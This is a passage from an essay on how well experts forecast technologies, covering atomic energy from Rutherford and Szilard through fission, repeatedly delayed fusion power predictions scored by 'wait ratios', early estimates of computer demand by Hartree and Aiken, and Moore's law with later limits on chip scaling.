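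Rutherford's other remarks were mixed. In 1922 he assured a friend that he slept soundly because, if atomic disintegration were feasible, it would already have happened on a planet this old. *The Power of the Atom* (1923), a report in New Zealand's Evening Star, described him as doubtful that people could control the atom, though it made a partial exception for uranium and thorium. But around 1930 he took aside Maurice Hankey, secretary of the committee that planned Britain's defence, and suggested that experiments on the nucleus might one day matter to the country. The story comes from Hankey, who confirmed it to a historian many years later, and Rutherford may only have been making conversation.

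Rutherford's 1936 lecture is better evidence, because he published it. He was again discouraging about accelerators, but said that the neutron had opened up new possibilities, if someone could find a way of "producing slow neutrons in quantity with little expenditure of energy". James Chadwick had discovered the neutron, a particle with no electric charge, in Rutherford's laboratory in 1932, and Fermi's group in Rome had since found that slow neutrons are especially good at causing nuclear reactions. A nuclear reactor meets Rutherford's condition, but he died in 1937, before one was built.

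### Szilard's chain reaction

Szilard had fled Germany and was living in London when he read about Rutherford's speech in the newspapers. By his own account, he was crossing Southampton Row when he saw how Rutherford might be wrong. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough piece of it could keep a reaction going by itself.

In a neutron chain reaction, the reactions themselves supply the projectiles, so no energy is spent accelerating them. Nuclei do not repel a neutron, and it loses hardly any energy to electrons, so it keeps moving until a nucleus absorbs it or it escapes. Let $k$ be the average number of neutrons from each reaction that go on to cause another. One neutron then leads to $k^n$ neutrons after $n$ steps. If $k$ is 2, eighty steps produce about $10^{24}$ neutrons, enough to split roughly half a kilogram of uranium. If $k$ is 0.99, the reaction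 dies away after splitting about a hundred nuclei. A reactor keeps $k$ at 1, and a bomb needs it well above 1.

Size matters because neutrons escape through the surface. A larger lump has less surface for its volume, so it loses a smaller share of its neutrons. This is the same square-cube law that had misled Simon Newcomb about aeroplanes, but here it helps the inventor. Szilard saw that a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, now called the critical mass, and put the idea into a patent application in the spring of 1934. He later assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

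Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction. His first choice, beryllium, looked unstable only because physicists had the wrong figure for the mass of helium. His patent application named uranium and thorium as possibilities, but he did not foresee that a nucleus could break in half. Parts of the scheme relied on clusters of neutrons that nobody had observed. Szilard had taken an earlier plan, which used charged particles, to Rutherford, and told a friend that he had been "thrown out" of the office. Rutherford was right about that plan, which would have failed for the same reason as the lithium experiment.

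Szilard then wanted to test all 92 known elements one by one. He thought £2,000 would pay for it, but could not raise the money. The physicist Patrick Blackett told him he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England. G. P. Thomson, another physicist, also showed no enthusiasm, though he would help to start Britain's uranium research six years later.

Szilard had believed in the chain reaction longer than anyone, but by the end of 1938 he had tried his last promising candidate element, indium, without success. On 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty asking to withdraw the patent. Two days earlier, in Berlin, Otto Hahn had written to his former colleague Lise Meitner that he and Fritz Strassmann had bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Meitner, who had escaped to Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium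 nucleus had split in two and released about 200 MeV. Szilard learned in January that uranium, the element he had been looking for, had been split, and on the 26th he cabled the Admiralty to disregard his letter.

When Bohr heard the news, he said, "Oh, what fools we have been!" Physicists had been splitting uranium for years without realizing it. Fermi's group bombarded it with neutrons in Rome in 1934, but mistook the products for new elements heavier than uranium. Badash and colleagues found no sign that anybody had speculated about heavy nuclei splitting, but the German chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that Fermi's uranium might have broken into several large pieces. She did not test the idea, and hardly anyone took it up.

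### Fermi's ten percent

Whether fission could produce a chain reaction depended on how many neutrons, if any, a splitting nucleus released. After fission was discovered, Szilard thought that it must release some, and he wanted to keep any such result from Germany. Around the beginning of February 1939 he asked Isidor Rabi, a physicist at Columbia University in New York, to put this to Fermi, who had just moved there. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask him why, he said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and made a chain reaction possible. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

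Szilard dictated this version from memory about twenty years after the conversation. He had already mentioned "Nuts!" and the remote possibility in an interview in February 1945, but the notes of that interview contain no percentage. The number may be accurate, but there is less evidence for it than for the rest of the account.

The story is popular with people who worry about AI. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats Fermi's answer as a mistake. It asks what physical argument could have led him to ten percent, and suggests that the idea may simply have felt crazy. But it skips the more than five years between Szilard's idea in 1933 and the conversation with Fermi. In 1933 ten percent would have been a generous estimate, because physicists knew of no element that would make the scheme work. By 1939 they knew of one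 that split, and Fermi should have given the idea a much better chance.

Physicists had good reason to expect fission to release neutrons. A uranium-235 nucleus that has absorbed a neutron contains 92 protons and 144 neutrons. Suppose it splits into barium, with 56 protons, and krypton, with 36. The heaviest stable forms of those elements contain 82 and 50 neutrons, or 132 in total, which leaves 12 over. Szilard said that he saw this surplus at once. At Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer first "proved" that fission was impossible. Within hours he saw the evidence on an oscilloscope, and within minutes of that he suggested that fission should also release neutrons. Fermi had the same idea independently of Szilard and had spoken about it in Washington in January.

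But surplus neutrons do not guarantee a chain reaction. Most of them stay in the fragments and turn into protons by radioactive decay. On average only about 2.5 escape per fission, and in natural uranium many of those are absorbed without causing another. When Fermi, Szilard and Herbert Anderson tried natural uranium with ordinary water that spring, the results looked promising until George Placzek pointed out a flaw in their reasoning. That combination cannot sustain a chain reaction. The Chicago reactor needed exceptionally pure graphite, and even then it worked only by a small margin. If Fermi saw a 50 percent chance that fission released neutrons, and a one-in-five chance that a chain reaction would follow if it did, ten percent was a sensible estimate.

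A weaker defence of Fermi is that uranium ores had lain in the ground for ages without exploding. Frisch reasoned this way in early 1939 when a colleague suggested a chain reaction to him, much as Rutherford had in his letter of 1922. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* argues that engineers can arrange atoms in ways not found in nature. The premise was also false, because scientists discovered in 1972 that uranium deposits at Oklo in Gabon had sustained a chain reaction about two billion years ago.

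One outcome cannot refute a forecast of ten percent, as the opening section explained. Ten percent was probably too low given what Fermi knew about the 12 spare neutrons, but it was not absurd. Dismissing the possibility as "Nuts!" was the worse mistake. Rabi's objection would have held even if ten percent had been exactly right, because the physicists were deciding whether to take precautions, and a ten percent chance of an atomic bomb was ample reason to take them.

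Fermi did not act as though the chance were negligible. He was already setting up an experiment to look for the neutrons, and by early March both his group and Szilard's had found them. That month he briefed the US Navy. But he then spent the summer studying cosmic rays, while Szilard worked out that graphite looked promising. According to *Fermi and Szilard* (Byers, 2002), Fermi remained sceptical about a bomb, while Szilard believed one could be built. Yet Fermi was the one who made the reactor work. *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* (Wattenberg, 1993) describes the 1942 test as a quantitative experiment in which Fermi decided on every cautious step and measurement.

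### Doubts about a bomb

In February 1939 Bohr worked out that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, a form that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. The rest is nearly all uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. A bomb would therefore need almost pure uranium-235. The two forms are chemically alike and differ in weight by little more than one percent, so separating them is very hard. Even a perfect process would need about 140 kilograms of natural uranium to yield one kilogram of uranium-235.

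Bohr discussed this with colleagues at Princeton on 16 April and concluded that nobody could make a bomb, because "it would take the entire efforts of a country". The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, cost two billion dollars and needed huge industrial plants. Like the people who thought that no one would pay for a trip to the Moon, Bohr was close to right about the effort but underestimated what a government would spend.

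British opinion was divided. On 22 April Joliot-Curie's team in Paris reported that each fission released 3.5 neutrons on average. Thomson, by then at Imperial College in London, took this seriously enough to urge the government to secure supplies of uranium, although he gave a power source an even chance and thought an explosive far less likely. His even chance looks better than Fermi's ten percent, but Thomson gave it after physicists had detected the neutrons, and the French figure was too high. Neither man set a deadline. Henry Tizard, the government's chief scientific adviser, did not believe anyone could make a bomb. Neither did Frederick Lindemann, the Oxford physicist who advised Winston Churchill and usually disagreed with Tizard.

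Szilard was right that an atomic bomb was possible, but he expected it to be too heavy for an aeroplane. The letter to President Roosevelt that he drafted for Einstein in August 1939 described a bomb carried into a port by boat. In August 1945, American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Two former doubters changed the outlook. Frisch had thought that fission would release too few neutrons for a chain reaction. Rudolf Peierls, a German-born theorist at Birmingham, had published a paper on critical mass in 1939 because he thought it unlikely that enough uranium-235 could be separated. In the spring of 1940 they calculated how much pure uranium-235 a bomb would need. Fast neutrons can sustain the reaction in the pure isotope, so a bomb needs no graphite or water to slow them down, and the reaction can release enough energy for an explosion before the metal blows itself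 apart. Their result was a few kilograms, compared with earlier estimates of tons, and a separation plant might produce that much in time to affect the war.

Frisch and Peierls's estimate of the critical mass was too low. A bare sphere of uranium-235 needs about 50 kilograms, and the Hiroshima bomb contained more than that. Their conclusion that a bomb was feasible still held because earlier estimates had been much further off. The calculation revived a British effort that had been close to stopping. American work sped up only in late 1941, after the physicist Mark Oliphant told his American colleagues about the memorandum, as Byers recounts. The first bomb exploded in New Mexico in July 1945, a little over five years after Frisch and Peierls wrote the memorandum.

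### What the sceptics had right

The sceptics were right about every process they considered. Firing protons at light nuclei never produced a surplus of energy, and nobody learned to speed up the decay of radium. Badash and colleagues observe that the optimists were counting on improvements to known reactions, and that no one expected an atom to break into large pieces. Soddy and Vernadsky were right about the outcome but did not know how it would come about. Both camps included Nobel laureates, with Soddy, Aston and Joliot-Curie among the optimists and Rutherford, Millikan, Einstein and Bohr among the sceptics.

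The discovery that fission by neutrons releases more neutrons proved the sceptics wrong, because it meant that each reaction could trigger the next. Fission's large energy would not have been enough on its own. At 200 MeV, fission yields about twelve times as much energy as splitting lithium, but with Rutherford's proton beam it would still have fallen short of break-even by a factor of about 500,000.

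H. H. Sheldon, who chaired the physics department at New York University, was one of the Americans whom reporters asked about Rutherford's speech in 1933. He doubted it for the right reason, because he did not accept that physicists had run out of "new and fundamental principles" to discover. But he did not say what the new principle might be or when it would appear, and the same argument could support almost any forecast. Newcomb had relied on an undiscovered force to carry people across the oceans by air, and no one ever found such a force.

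## Fusion power and cheap nuclear electricity

After the war, people who worked on nuclear energy began to make the opposite mistake. They had seen fission go from an unexpected laboratory result to a working reactor in four years and to a bomb in under seven. Several of them expected almost free electricity, and then fusion power, to follow about as quickly. Fission power stations were built, but customers still pay for their electricity. No fusion power station exists at the end of 2026, so many of the wait ratios for fusion are only upper limits.

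### "Too cheap to meter"

On 16 September 1954 Lewis Strauss, a former banker who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a dinner of science writers that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also expected those children to know of great famines only from history. He said he was speaking for himself, because a serious government body should not make predictions.

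Defenders of nuclear power have often said that Strauss meant fusion, which he could not name because the American programme was still secret. Thomas Wellock, historian at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), found nothing in Strauss's papers to support this when he checked for the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*. Both the speech and the suggestions his staff had sent him dealt with fission. A few days later, when radio reporters asked about commercial power from "atomic piles" (fission reactors), Strauss said the day might be "close at hand" and that he hoped to live to see it (he died in 1974). When he discussed fusion in public, in August 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect, stressing the word "very". This was a better forecast than most physicists were giving.

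The power companies objected to the phrase. The president of one Ohio utility pointed out that fuel is only a small part of a customer's bill, so even if uranium were free, customers would still pay for the reactor, its staff and the wires. "Our children" is vague about timing, but if it means thirty years, the wait ratio is at most 0.42.

The mathematician John von Neumann, then a member of Strauss's commission, made a more cautious version of the same forecast in *Can We Survive Technology?* in June 1955. He wrote that "a few decades hence energy may be free—just like the unmetered air". He first supposed that a decade of large-scale industrial effort would greatly improve reactors, that industry might in the long run move from fission to a more abundant nuclear source, and that engineers would probably stop using nuclear heat merely to raise steam. Seventy-one years later, nearly all nuclear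 power stations still raise steam. Nobody can strictly refute the forecast because he wrote "may", but he was plainly far too hopeful about the cost.

### What a fusion power station needs

Fusion joins light nuclei into heavier ones. The easiest fuel to fuse is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, which produces helium and a neutron. The nuclei repel one another, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which requires a temperature of about 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons. The plasma cools if it touches a solid wall and expands if nothing confines it. Some machines hold a low-density plasma in place with magnetic fields. Others use lasers to crush a pellet of fuel so quickly that it fuses before it can expand.

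Scientific gain, written $Q$, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. Break-even is a $Q$ of 1. A power station needs much more, because it loses energy both in heating the fuel and in turning the heat back into electricity. Roughly, it has electricity to sell only if

$$Q \times \eta_{\text{in}} \times \eta_{\text{out}} > 1$$

where $\eta_{\text{in}}$ is the share of the electricity used that reaches the fuel and $\eta_{\text{out}}$ is the share of the fusion heat that becomes electricity. If these are 50% and 40%, $Q$ has to exceed 5. The plant must also run for months on end, breed its own tritium and compete on price. A forecaster who says "fusion" could mean any stage of this.

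### Bhabha's two decades

Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's atomic energy programme, presided over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva in August 1955. In his opening address, partly reprinted in IAEA (2008), he predicted that within twenty years somebody would find a way of "liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner". His reasons were that no known science ruled it out and that the first fission reactor was less than fifteen years old.

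Bhabha was right only on the loosest reading, which counts the tiny amount of genuine controlled fusion that a machine at Los Alamos in New Mexico produced in 1958, 17 years before his deadline. He also said that the world's energy problem would then "truly have been solved forever", and a tiny amount of fusion does not solve it. His wait ratio is 0.30 if he meant break-even, which a laser experiment passed in December 2022, and at most 0.28 if he meant power stations.

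According to a story in the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, reporters at the next conference asked Bhabha how long fusion would take now, and he answered, "Twenty minus two." That conference met three years after the first, so either Bhabha or the storyteller was off by a year.

### ZETA's neutrons

John Cockcroft, who had split lithium with Ernest Walton in 1932, headed British nuclear research by the 1950s. His laboratory at Harwell had built ZETA, then the largest fusion machine in the world. It passed a large current through a ring of deuterium, and the current's magnetic field squeezed and heated the gas. In August 1957 ZETA began producing neutrons, in about the number expected from fusion at five million degrees.

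According to ITER's *Sixty years ago* (2018), a history from the international fusion project in France, Cockcroft opened a press conference in January 1958 by saying that nobody had definitely proved where the neutrons came from. When reporters pressed him, he said he was "90 percent certain" that the neutrons came from fusion. One newspaper announced "A Sun of our own!" Peter Thonemann, who led the ZETA team, would not commit himself, and the American astrophysicist Lyman Spitzer pointed out in *Nature* that the reported temperatures did not fit the theory.

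In thermonuclear fusion the whole plasma is hot and its nuclei collide at random. In ZETA, instabilities in the plasma accelerated a few deuterium nuclei, which struck slower ones and released neutrons. This process could never have led to a power station, because most of the fast nuclei lose their energy without fusing, as Cockcroft's protons had when he fired them at lithium. In July 1957 Anderson, Baker and colleagues at Berkeley had reported the same effect in a simpler machine, in *Neutron Production in Linear Deuterium Pinches*. They measured the neutrons' energies and traced the neutrons to a small group of nuclei accelerated along the tube. Harwell withdrew its claim in May 1958, after finding that at least 95% of ZETA's neutrons were not thermonuclear.

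Cockcroft was more careful about dates. He told reporters that fusion power "couldn't possibly be less than ten years" away, according to Time's *Toward H-Power*, and might take fifty. His best guess was "twenty plus". AI pioneers now give similarly wide ranges, but Cockcroft's was still too narrow. Almost 69 years have passed without fusion power, so even his fifty-year figure has a wait ratio of at most 0.73.

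In September, after the retraction, Cockcroft endorsed Thonemann's estimate that break-even might well take ten years, with at least ten more needed to find out whether an economic power station was practical. He added that the physicist Edward Teller expected it to take even longer. Teller compared fusion research to flying a hundred years earlier, and said that it needed a surprise that researchers were not yet clever enough to recognise. Teller is also said to have expected fusion power before 2000, which would give a ratio of at most 0.62.

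By 1968 the Soviet tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic machine, was starting to give much better results. That February David Rose, a leading American fusion engineer, said that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years after that. Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* (2018) reprinted the forecast. The latest date in his range, 2003, passed without fusion power reaching the grid.

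### The plan that depended on money

In July 1976, the US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* set out five schedules, which it called Logics. Each ended with a demonstration reactor intended to show that fusion electricity was commercially practical. Costs are in 1978 dollars and cover the period from 1978 to the reactor's first operation.

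| Schedule | Demonstration reactor | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Logic I: steady research | "might never be built" | not given |
| Logic II: moderate growth | about 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| Logic III: aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| Logic IV: accelerated | early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| Logic V: maximum effort | about 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Logic II would have cost more in total than the two faster schedules because the laboratories would have had to stay open longer. In 1980 Congress passed an act calling for a demonstration plant around 2000, at a cost of $20 billion. The energy crisis then eased, and the government never carried out the act.

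Stephen Dean, who chaired the group that wrote the 1976 plan, compared the planned budgets with the actual ones in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004). For 1990, Logic III called for $746 million in 1978 dollars. The actual budget was $318 million, or $160 million to $190 million in 1978 dollars, depending on the price index. That was at most about a quarter of the plan. By 1997 the budget had fallen to $225 million, roughly $100 million in 1978 dollars, when even Logic II called for $582 million. A government panel had meanwhile proposed a new date of 2025, which also depended on rising budgets. But for 1996 Congress gave the programme 40% less than the Department of Energy had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*.

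The planners therefore have a good defence. They said in advance that the 1998 date depended on a specific dollar amount of funding each year, and the United States did not provide it. If anything, they were right about Logic I, since the country funded something close to it and has no fusion reactor.

This defence does not cover Bhabha or Cockcroft, who did not mention money in their recorded forecasts. It also leaves open whether Logic III would have worked, since the plan assumed good results in physics as well as full budgets. The projects that did receive their money suggest that good results were not a safe assumption. Congress paid for the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, which was due to start in mid-1981 but started in December 1982. Its best result in the 1990s was a $Q$ of about 0.3. ITER, an international tokamak that its members agreed to build in 2006, was due to make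 its first plasma in 2016. Its 2024 schedule puts the start of research in 2034 and deuterium-tritium operation in 2039.

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser in California, is a stronger test because the government funded it mainly for nuclear weapons research, so it escaped the cuts to fusion energy. Dean wrote in 2004 that it aimed to ignite a fuel pellet "some time around 2010". The laser was ready in 2009 but didn't achieve ignition until December 2022, so the wait from 2004 was three times as long as predicted. Lack of money explains why nobody built the 1998 reactor, but it would probably have been late even with full funding.

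### Counting the forecasts

Fusion researchers have joked for decades that fusion is thirty years away and always will be. In 2026, a Gizmodo reporter tried to find the joke's origin for *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?* but could not. In *Fusion power's future*, the physicist Peter Turchi draws on his 60 years in the field to give a different version, in which the reactor was ten years away when the programmes were ten years old, twenty years away when they were twenty, and so on.

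Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, measured how forecasts of fusion's arrival have changed over time. They searched three academic databases for phrases such as "years away" and collected 45 publications from 1986 to 2022. They recorded how long each gave until a first plant supplied the grid or until fusion became commercial, and then fitted trend lines. The straight lines show the expected wait shrinking by 2.5 years per decade for a first plant and 4.3 for commercial fusion, but neither trend is statistically significant. Curved lines fit better, and put the expected wait for a first plant at 19.3 years around 1993, 28.3 around 2003, 27.8 around 2013 and 17.8 in 2023.

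Those figures put the first plant in about 2012, then 2031, then 2041, and then 2041 again. If they are right, the expected date stopped slipping after 2013, which contradicts both the joke and Turchi's rule. But the data are poor. Only one of the first-plant forecasts is from before 2000, so the figure for 1993 is mostly guesswork. About a dozen entries just repeat the joke, including one from a book written to dispel it. Another entry lists Dean's history as a forecast that a plant would run by 2025, though Dean was only describing the date the government panel had proposed in 1990. Nobody seems to have kept a proper record of fusion forecasts as people made them.

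### Since ignition

In December 2022 NIF's laser delivered 2.05 megajoules to a pellet, which released 3.15 megajoules, a $Q$ of about 1.5. By April 2025 the record $Q$ was 4.13. However, the laser draws about 300 megajoules of electricity for each shot, and less than 1% of that energy reaches the target. If 40% of the heat became electricity, NIF would need a $Q$ of about 360 to power itself, by the formula above. A commercial plant would use much more efficient lasers and fire them several times a second.

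The computer designer Danny Hillis came closest to the date of ignition. The Long Now Foundation's *A Fusion Breakthrough, a Lesson on the Pace of Progress* reports that in 2010 he bet it would happen by the end of 2020. He missed by two years. He had never worked on fusion, but the laser was already running when he made the bet, so his question was much easier than Cockcroft's.

| Forecast | Predicted wait | Wait so far, or actual wait | Wait ratio |
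|---|---|---|---|
| Bhabha, 1955: useful fusion energy | up to 20 years | 71 years, no power station | at most 0.28 |
| Cockcroft, January 1958: fusion power | 10 to 50 years | 68.9 years, not reached | at most 0.15 to 0.73 |
| Thonemann and Cockcroft, September 1958: break-even | 10 years | 64 years | 0.16 |
| Rose, 1968: power on the grid | 25 to 35 years | 58.8 years, not reached | at most 0.43 to 0.60 |
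| ERDA, 1976, Logic III: demonstration reactor | 22 years, if funded | 50 years, not reached | lapsed |
| Dean, 2004: ignition at NIF | about 6 years | 18 years | 0.33 |
| Hillis, 2010: ignition | 10 years | 12 years | about 0.83 |

More than fifty private companies were working on fusion by the middle of 2026, and they give earlier dates for fusion power than most public laboratories do. Britain's government plans to have a prototype power plant running by 2040. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a spinout of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said in early 2026 that it would start its test reactor in 2027, and it plans a power station in Virginia in the early 2030s. Helion, which began work on a plant in Washington State in 2025, has promised to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028.

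These companies have better magnets and computers than the planners of 1976 had, and billions of dollars in private money. They also need to keep investors interested, and short timelines help with that. In October 2014 the aerospace company Lockheed Martin said it could build a prototype of a compact fusion reactor within five years. It never did and has since dropped the project. Helion has promised commercial electricity in 2028, the earliest of the companies' current dates.

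## Computers and microchips

How well experts foresaw the computer depends on what they were forecasting. Some of the people who built the first electronic computers thought a handful of machines would serve a whole country, at a time when nuclear forecasters were expecting too much too soon. Engineers who forecast how fast the hardware would improve did much better, while those who forecast when it would stop improving have a mixed record.

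### How many computers a country needs

Douglas Hartree, a professor of mathematical physics at Cambridge, had programmed the American ENIAC computer in 1946 and knew as much about large calculations as anyone in Britain. According to *Early British Computers* (Lavington, 1980), he told a salesman from the electronics firm Ferranti in September 1951 that he could not see why the company meant to sell computers. Cambridge, Manchester and the National Physical Laboratory each had one, he said, and "I suppose there ought to be one in Scotland, but that's about all". Lavington took the story from a history of Ferranti's computer department that Bernard Swann circulated privately in 1975.

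Vivian Bowden, who sold computers for Ferranti from 1950 to 1953 and may have been that salesman, told a harsher version in a lecture published in 1970. Aldermary's *Dr Jack Howlett*, a page about one of Hartree's students, reprints it without naming Bowden. Hartree supposedly said that three computers "then being built" could do all the calculations the country would ever need, and that nobody else would need or be able to afford one. At least one detail is wrong, because the Cambridge machine had been running since May 1949, before Bowden joined Ferranti (Jones, 2004, *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*). Hartree died in 1958, before either version appeared. He probably said something of the kind, but the exact words are uncertain.

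Hartree's actions and statements in the 1940s make him look less short-sighted. In February 1946 the Royal Society asked him and Charles Galton Darwin, the director of the NPL, whether to pay for a computer at Manchester. According to the Computer Conservation Society's *Computer Resurrection* (2009), Darwin objected that the NPL's planned machine would be enough for the country, while Hartree recommended the grant, and the Society followed Hartree's advice. Darwin also wrote that year that quite possibly "one machine would suffice" for the whole country's problems, so Darwin's is the best-documented British forecast of this kind. That November Hartree told the *Daily Telegraph* that nobody could conceive how the new machines would affect civilisation. In 1947 he put the catering firm J. Lyons in touch with the Cambridge builders, and Lyons later built LEO, the first computer to do routine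 office work.

According to Lavington, Britain had about 220 commercially built computers by 1960 and about 6,500 a decade later. Hartree's figure of four was too low by a factor of 55 within nine years.

His estimate made sense if computers were for scientific calculation. In a BBC talk in May 1951 he defined an automatic machine as one that could "carry out numerical calculations of any length" without an operator's attention. He had told the *Telegraph* that such machines would make calculation a thousand times faster. At that speed, four could do the work of 4,000 people with desk calculators, which may well have been more than Britain employed on scientific sums. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Bertram Vivian Bowden*, the machines cost tens of thousands of pounds and often broke down, and people assumed that only qualified mathematicians could operate them. Even a sales document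 for the Manchester machine, the University of Manchester's *The Manchester Universal Electronic Computer*, lists scientific applications first, starting with determinants and matrices.

The mistake was to treat demand for calculation as fixed. When calculation became a thousand times faster, people did sums that nobody would have paid a clerk to do, and firms found that the same machines could handle payrolls and stock records. Some people saw this at the time. In July 1951, two months before Hartree's remark, Bowden himself gave a talk on business uses at a Manchester conference, according to History of Information's *Bertram V. Bowden, the First Computer Salesman in England*.

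The American counterpart is Howard Aiken, who designed the Harvard Mark I, a huge electromechanical calculator that began work in 1944. People have credited him with saying that the United States, or the world, would need only two, six or a dozen computers. Cohen (1998), in *Howard Aiken on the number of computers needed for the nation*, found documentary evidence that Aiken did once say one or two would suffice, but only for one special kind of use. The best-known account comes from Edward Cannon of the US National Bureau of Standards, who recalled Aiken telling the bureau in the late 1940s that there would never be enough work for more than one or two of the machines it was thinking of ordering. The story reached a wide readership in 1981 in Nancy Stern's *From ENIAC to UNIVAC*. By 1952 Aiken was describing the idea that half a dozen machines would do for the country as something people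 had "originally" thought.

Aiken cared about getting results from his machines, which he called "makin' numbers" (Harvard Magazine, 1999), and took little pleasure in building tools for others to use. In the mid-1950s he was still saying that if one basic design suited both differential equations and a department store's bills, it would be "the most amazing coincidence that I have ever encountered". One design did suit both, and Aiken had misjudged how general computers were despite building working ones for over a decade.

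The most famous forecast of this kind, that there was a world market for "maybe five computers", is almost certainly not genuine. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly made it in 1943. His biographer Kevin Maney doubts that he did and could find no speech or document containing the line, according to *a fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (Bott, 2005). The IEEE Computer Society's *watson sr* calls it "probably apocryphal". One of the earliest known attributions appeared in the German magazine *Der Spiegel* in May 1965, nine years after Watson died. In that version, he estimated American demand in the early 1950s at five computers at most. A 1985 San Diego newspaper column dated the remark to 1958, two years after his death.

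IBM says the "five computers" forecast attributed to Thomas Watson Sr. came from a misunderstanding of remarks by his son, according to *The Yale Book of Quotations*, as cited by Freakonomics. Thomas Watson Jr. told shareholders in April 1953 that IBM had taken plans for one model, the 701, to some 20 likely customers, expecting five orders, and had received 18. IBM eventually placed 19, mostly with the government, the armed forces and aircraft makers, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on May 21st*. Production costs had forced IBM to double the rent, and Watson Jr. was amazed that customers still paid it, according to History of Computer Communications. IBM underestimated demand by a factor of about four, but its estimate covered only one model and some 20 potential customers.

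### Moore's extrapolation

In April 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published "Cramming more components onto integrated circuits" in *Electronics* magazine. An integrated circuit is a silicon chip carrying many transistors and other components. Moore asked how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost per component. Packaging accounts for most of the cost when a chip has too few components, while a chip with too many is likely to contain a fault. The number that minimized the cost had been rising as manufacturing improved.

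His graph had five points. It started with a single transistor in 1959 and then showed one point a year from 1962 to 1965, by which time the number was about 64. It had doubled every year since 1962, and Moore saw no reason for this to change for at least ten years, so

$$64 \times 2^{10} = 65{,}536$$

In 1965 Gordon Moore forecast that a chip would hold 65,000 components by 1975. He later estimated that the industry had managed nine doublings in those ten years instead of ten. His figure was therefore about twice too high, but his forecast was only about a year early, which gives a wait ratio (forecast wait divided by actual wait) of about 0.9. Hardly any other forecast in this history gave both a number and a date and came so close.

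In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, attributed the doublings to larger chips, smaller components and better use of the empty space between components. He thought little empty space was left, so he expected the pace to slow to a doubling every two years by about 1980. Intel's 8086 processor of 1978 had 29,000 transistors, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip of 2022, had 80 billion. That is 21.4 doublings in 44 years, or one every 2.06 years. At the 1965 rate, the 2022 figure would have been about six million times higher. The popular version of Moore's law, with a doubling every 18 months, came from his Intel colleague David House, who was talking about chip performance.

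The 1965 article also mentioned home computers, without a date. Moore had forecast the number of components well, but he did not foresee what people would do with them. In the PBS documentary *Triumph of the Nerds* (1996), he recalled an engineer proposing that Intel build a home computer, some years before the personal computer took off. Moore asked what it would be good for, and the only answer was that a housewife could keep her recipes on it, so Intel dropped the idea.

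Forecasting the number of components on a chip, as Moore did, required less knowledge than forecasting how computers would be used. Hartree would have had to guess what millions of people would do with a machine at a price nobody had yet seen. Moore extrapolated a quantity that engineers had already measured. It rose through many separate improvements, so the trend did not depend on any one of them, and each improvement made chips cheaper, which brought in money for the next. From the 1990s, chip makers and their suppliers published joint roadmaps based on the trend and worked to meet them, which helped make the forecast come true. Alan Turing's 1950 forecast of computer memory, also a measurable quantity, did well too. Some studies have found forecasts about computing more accurate than those about other technologies.

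But hardware trends can break too, and insiders who extend them can then be badly wrong. In December 2000 Intel announced that its new transistors would allow processors with more than 400 million transistors, running at 10 gigahertz, "within the next five to ten years". Processors reached that transistor count on time, but after 26 years they have still not reached that speed, which gives a wait ratio of at most 0.19 to 0.38. Intel's fastest desktop processors only briefly exceed 6 gigahertz. Until about 2005, engineers had lowered the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, so a chip could run faster without getting hotter. Below about one volt, the transistors leaked too much current for this to continue, and raising the speed further produced too much heat.

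### When the shrinking would stop

In 1949, John von Neumann supposedly said that computer technology seemed to have reached its limits, but warned that such statements "tend to sound pretty silly in five years". Nobody seems to have traced the remark to a speech or paper, so it may not be his. People sometimes leave out the warning, which makes the remark look like a bad forecast.

Carver Mead of Caltech, who popularised the name "Moore's law", was one of the first to calculate a limit on how small transistors could get. In 1972 he and Bruce Hoeneisen calculated that transistors could become about ten times shorter before their insulation broke down, and that a square centimetre of silicon might hold 10 million to 100 million of them. Many engineers at the time thought the limit was much closer. Nvidia's H100 chip has about 10 billion transistors per square centimetre, a hundred times Mead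 and Hoeneisen's upper figure. Engineers had since changed the materials and transistor shape that the two had assumed.

Paul Packan, an Intel engineer, wrote in *Science* in 1999 that there were "currently no known solutions" to several problems in making transistors smaller. That was true at the time, but transistors continued to shrink. Chip makers began stretching the silicon crystal around 2003 to speed up the current, and they changed the insulating material in 2007.

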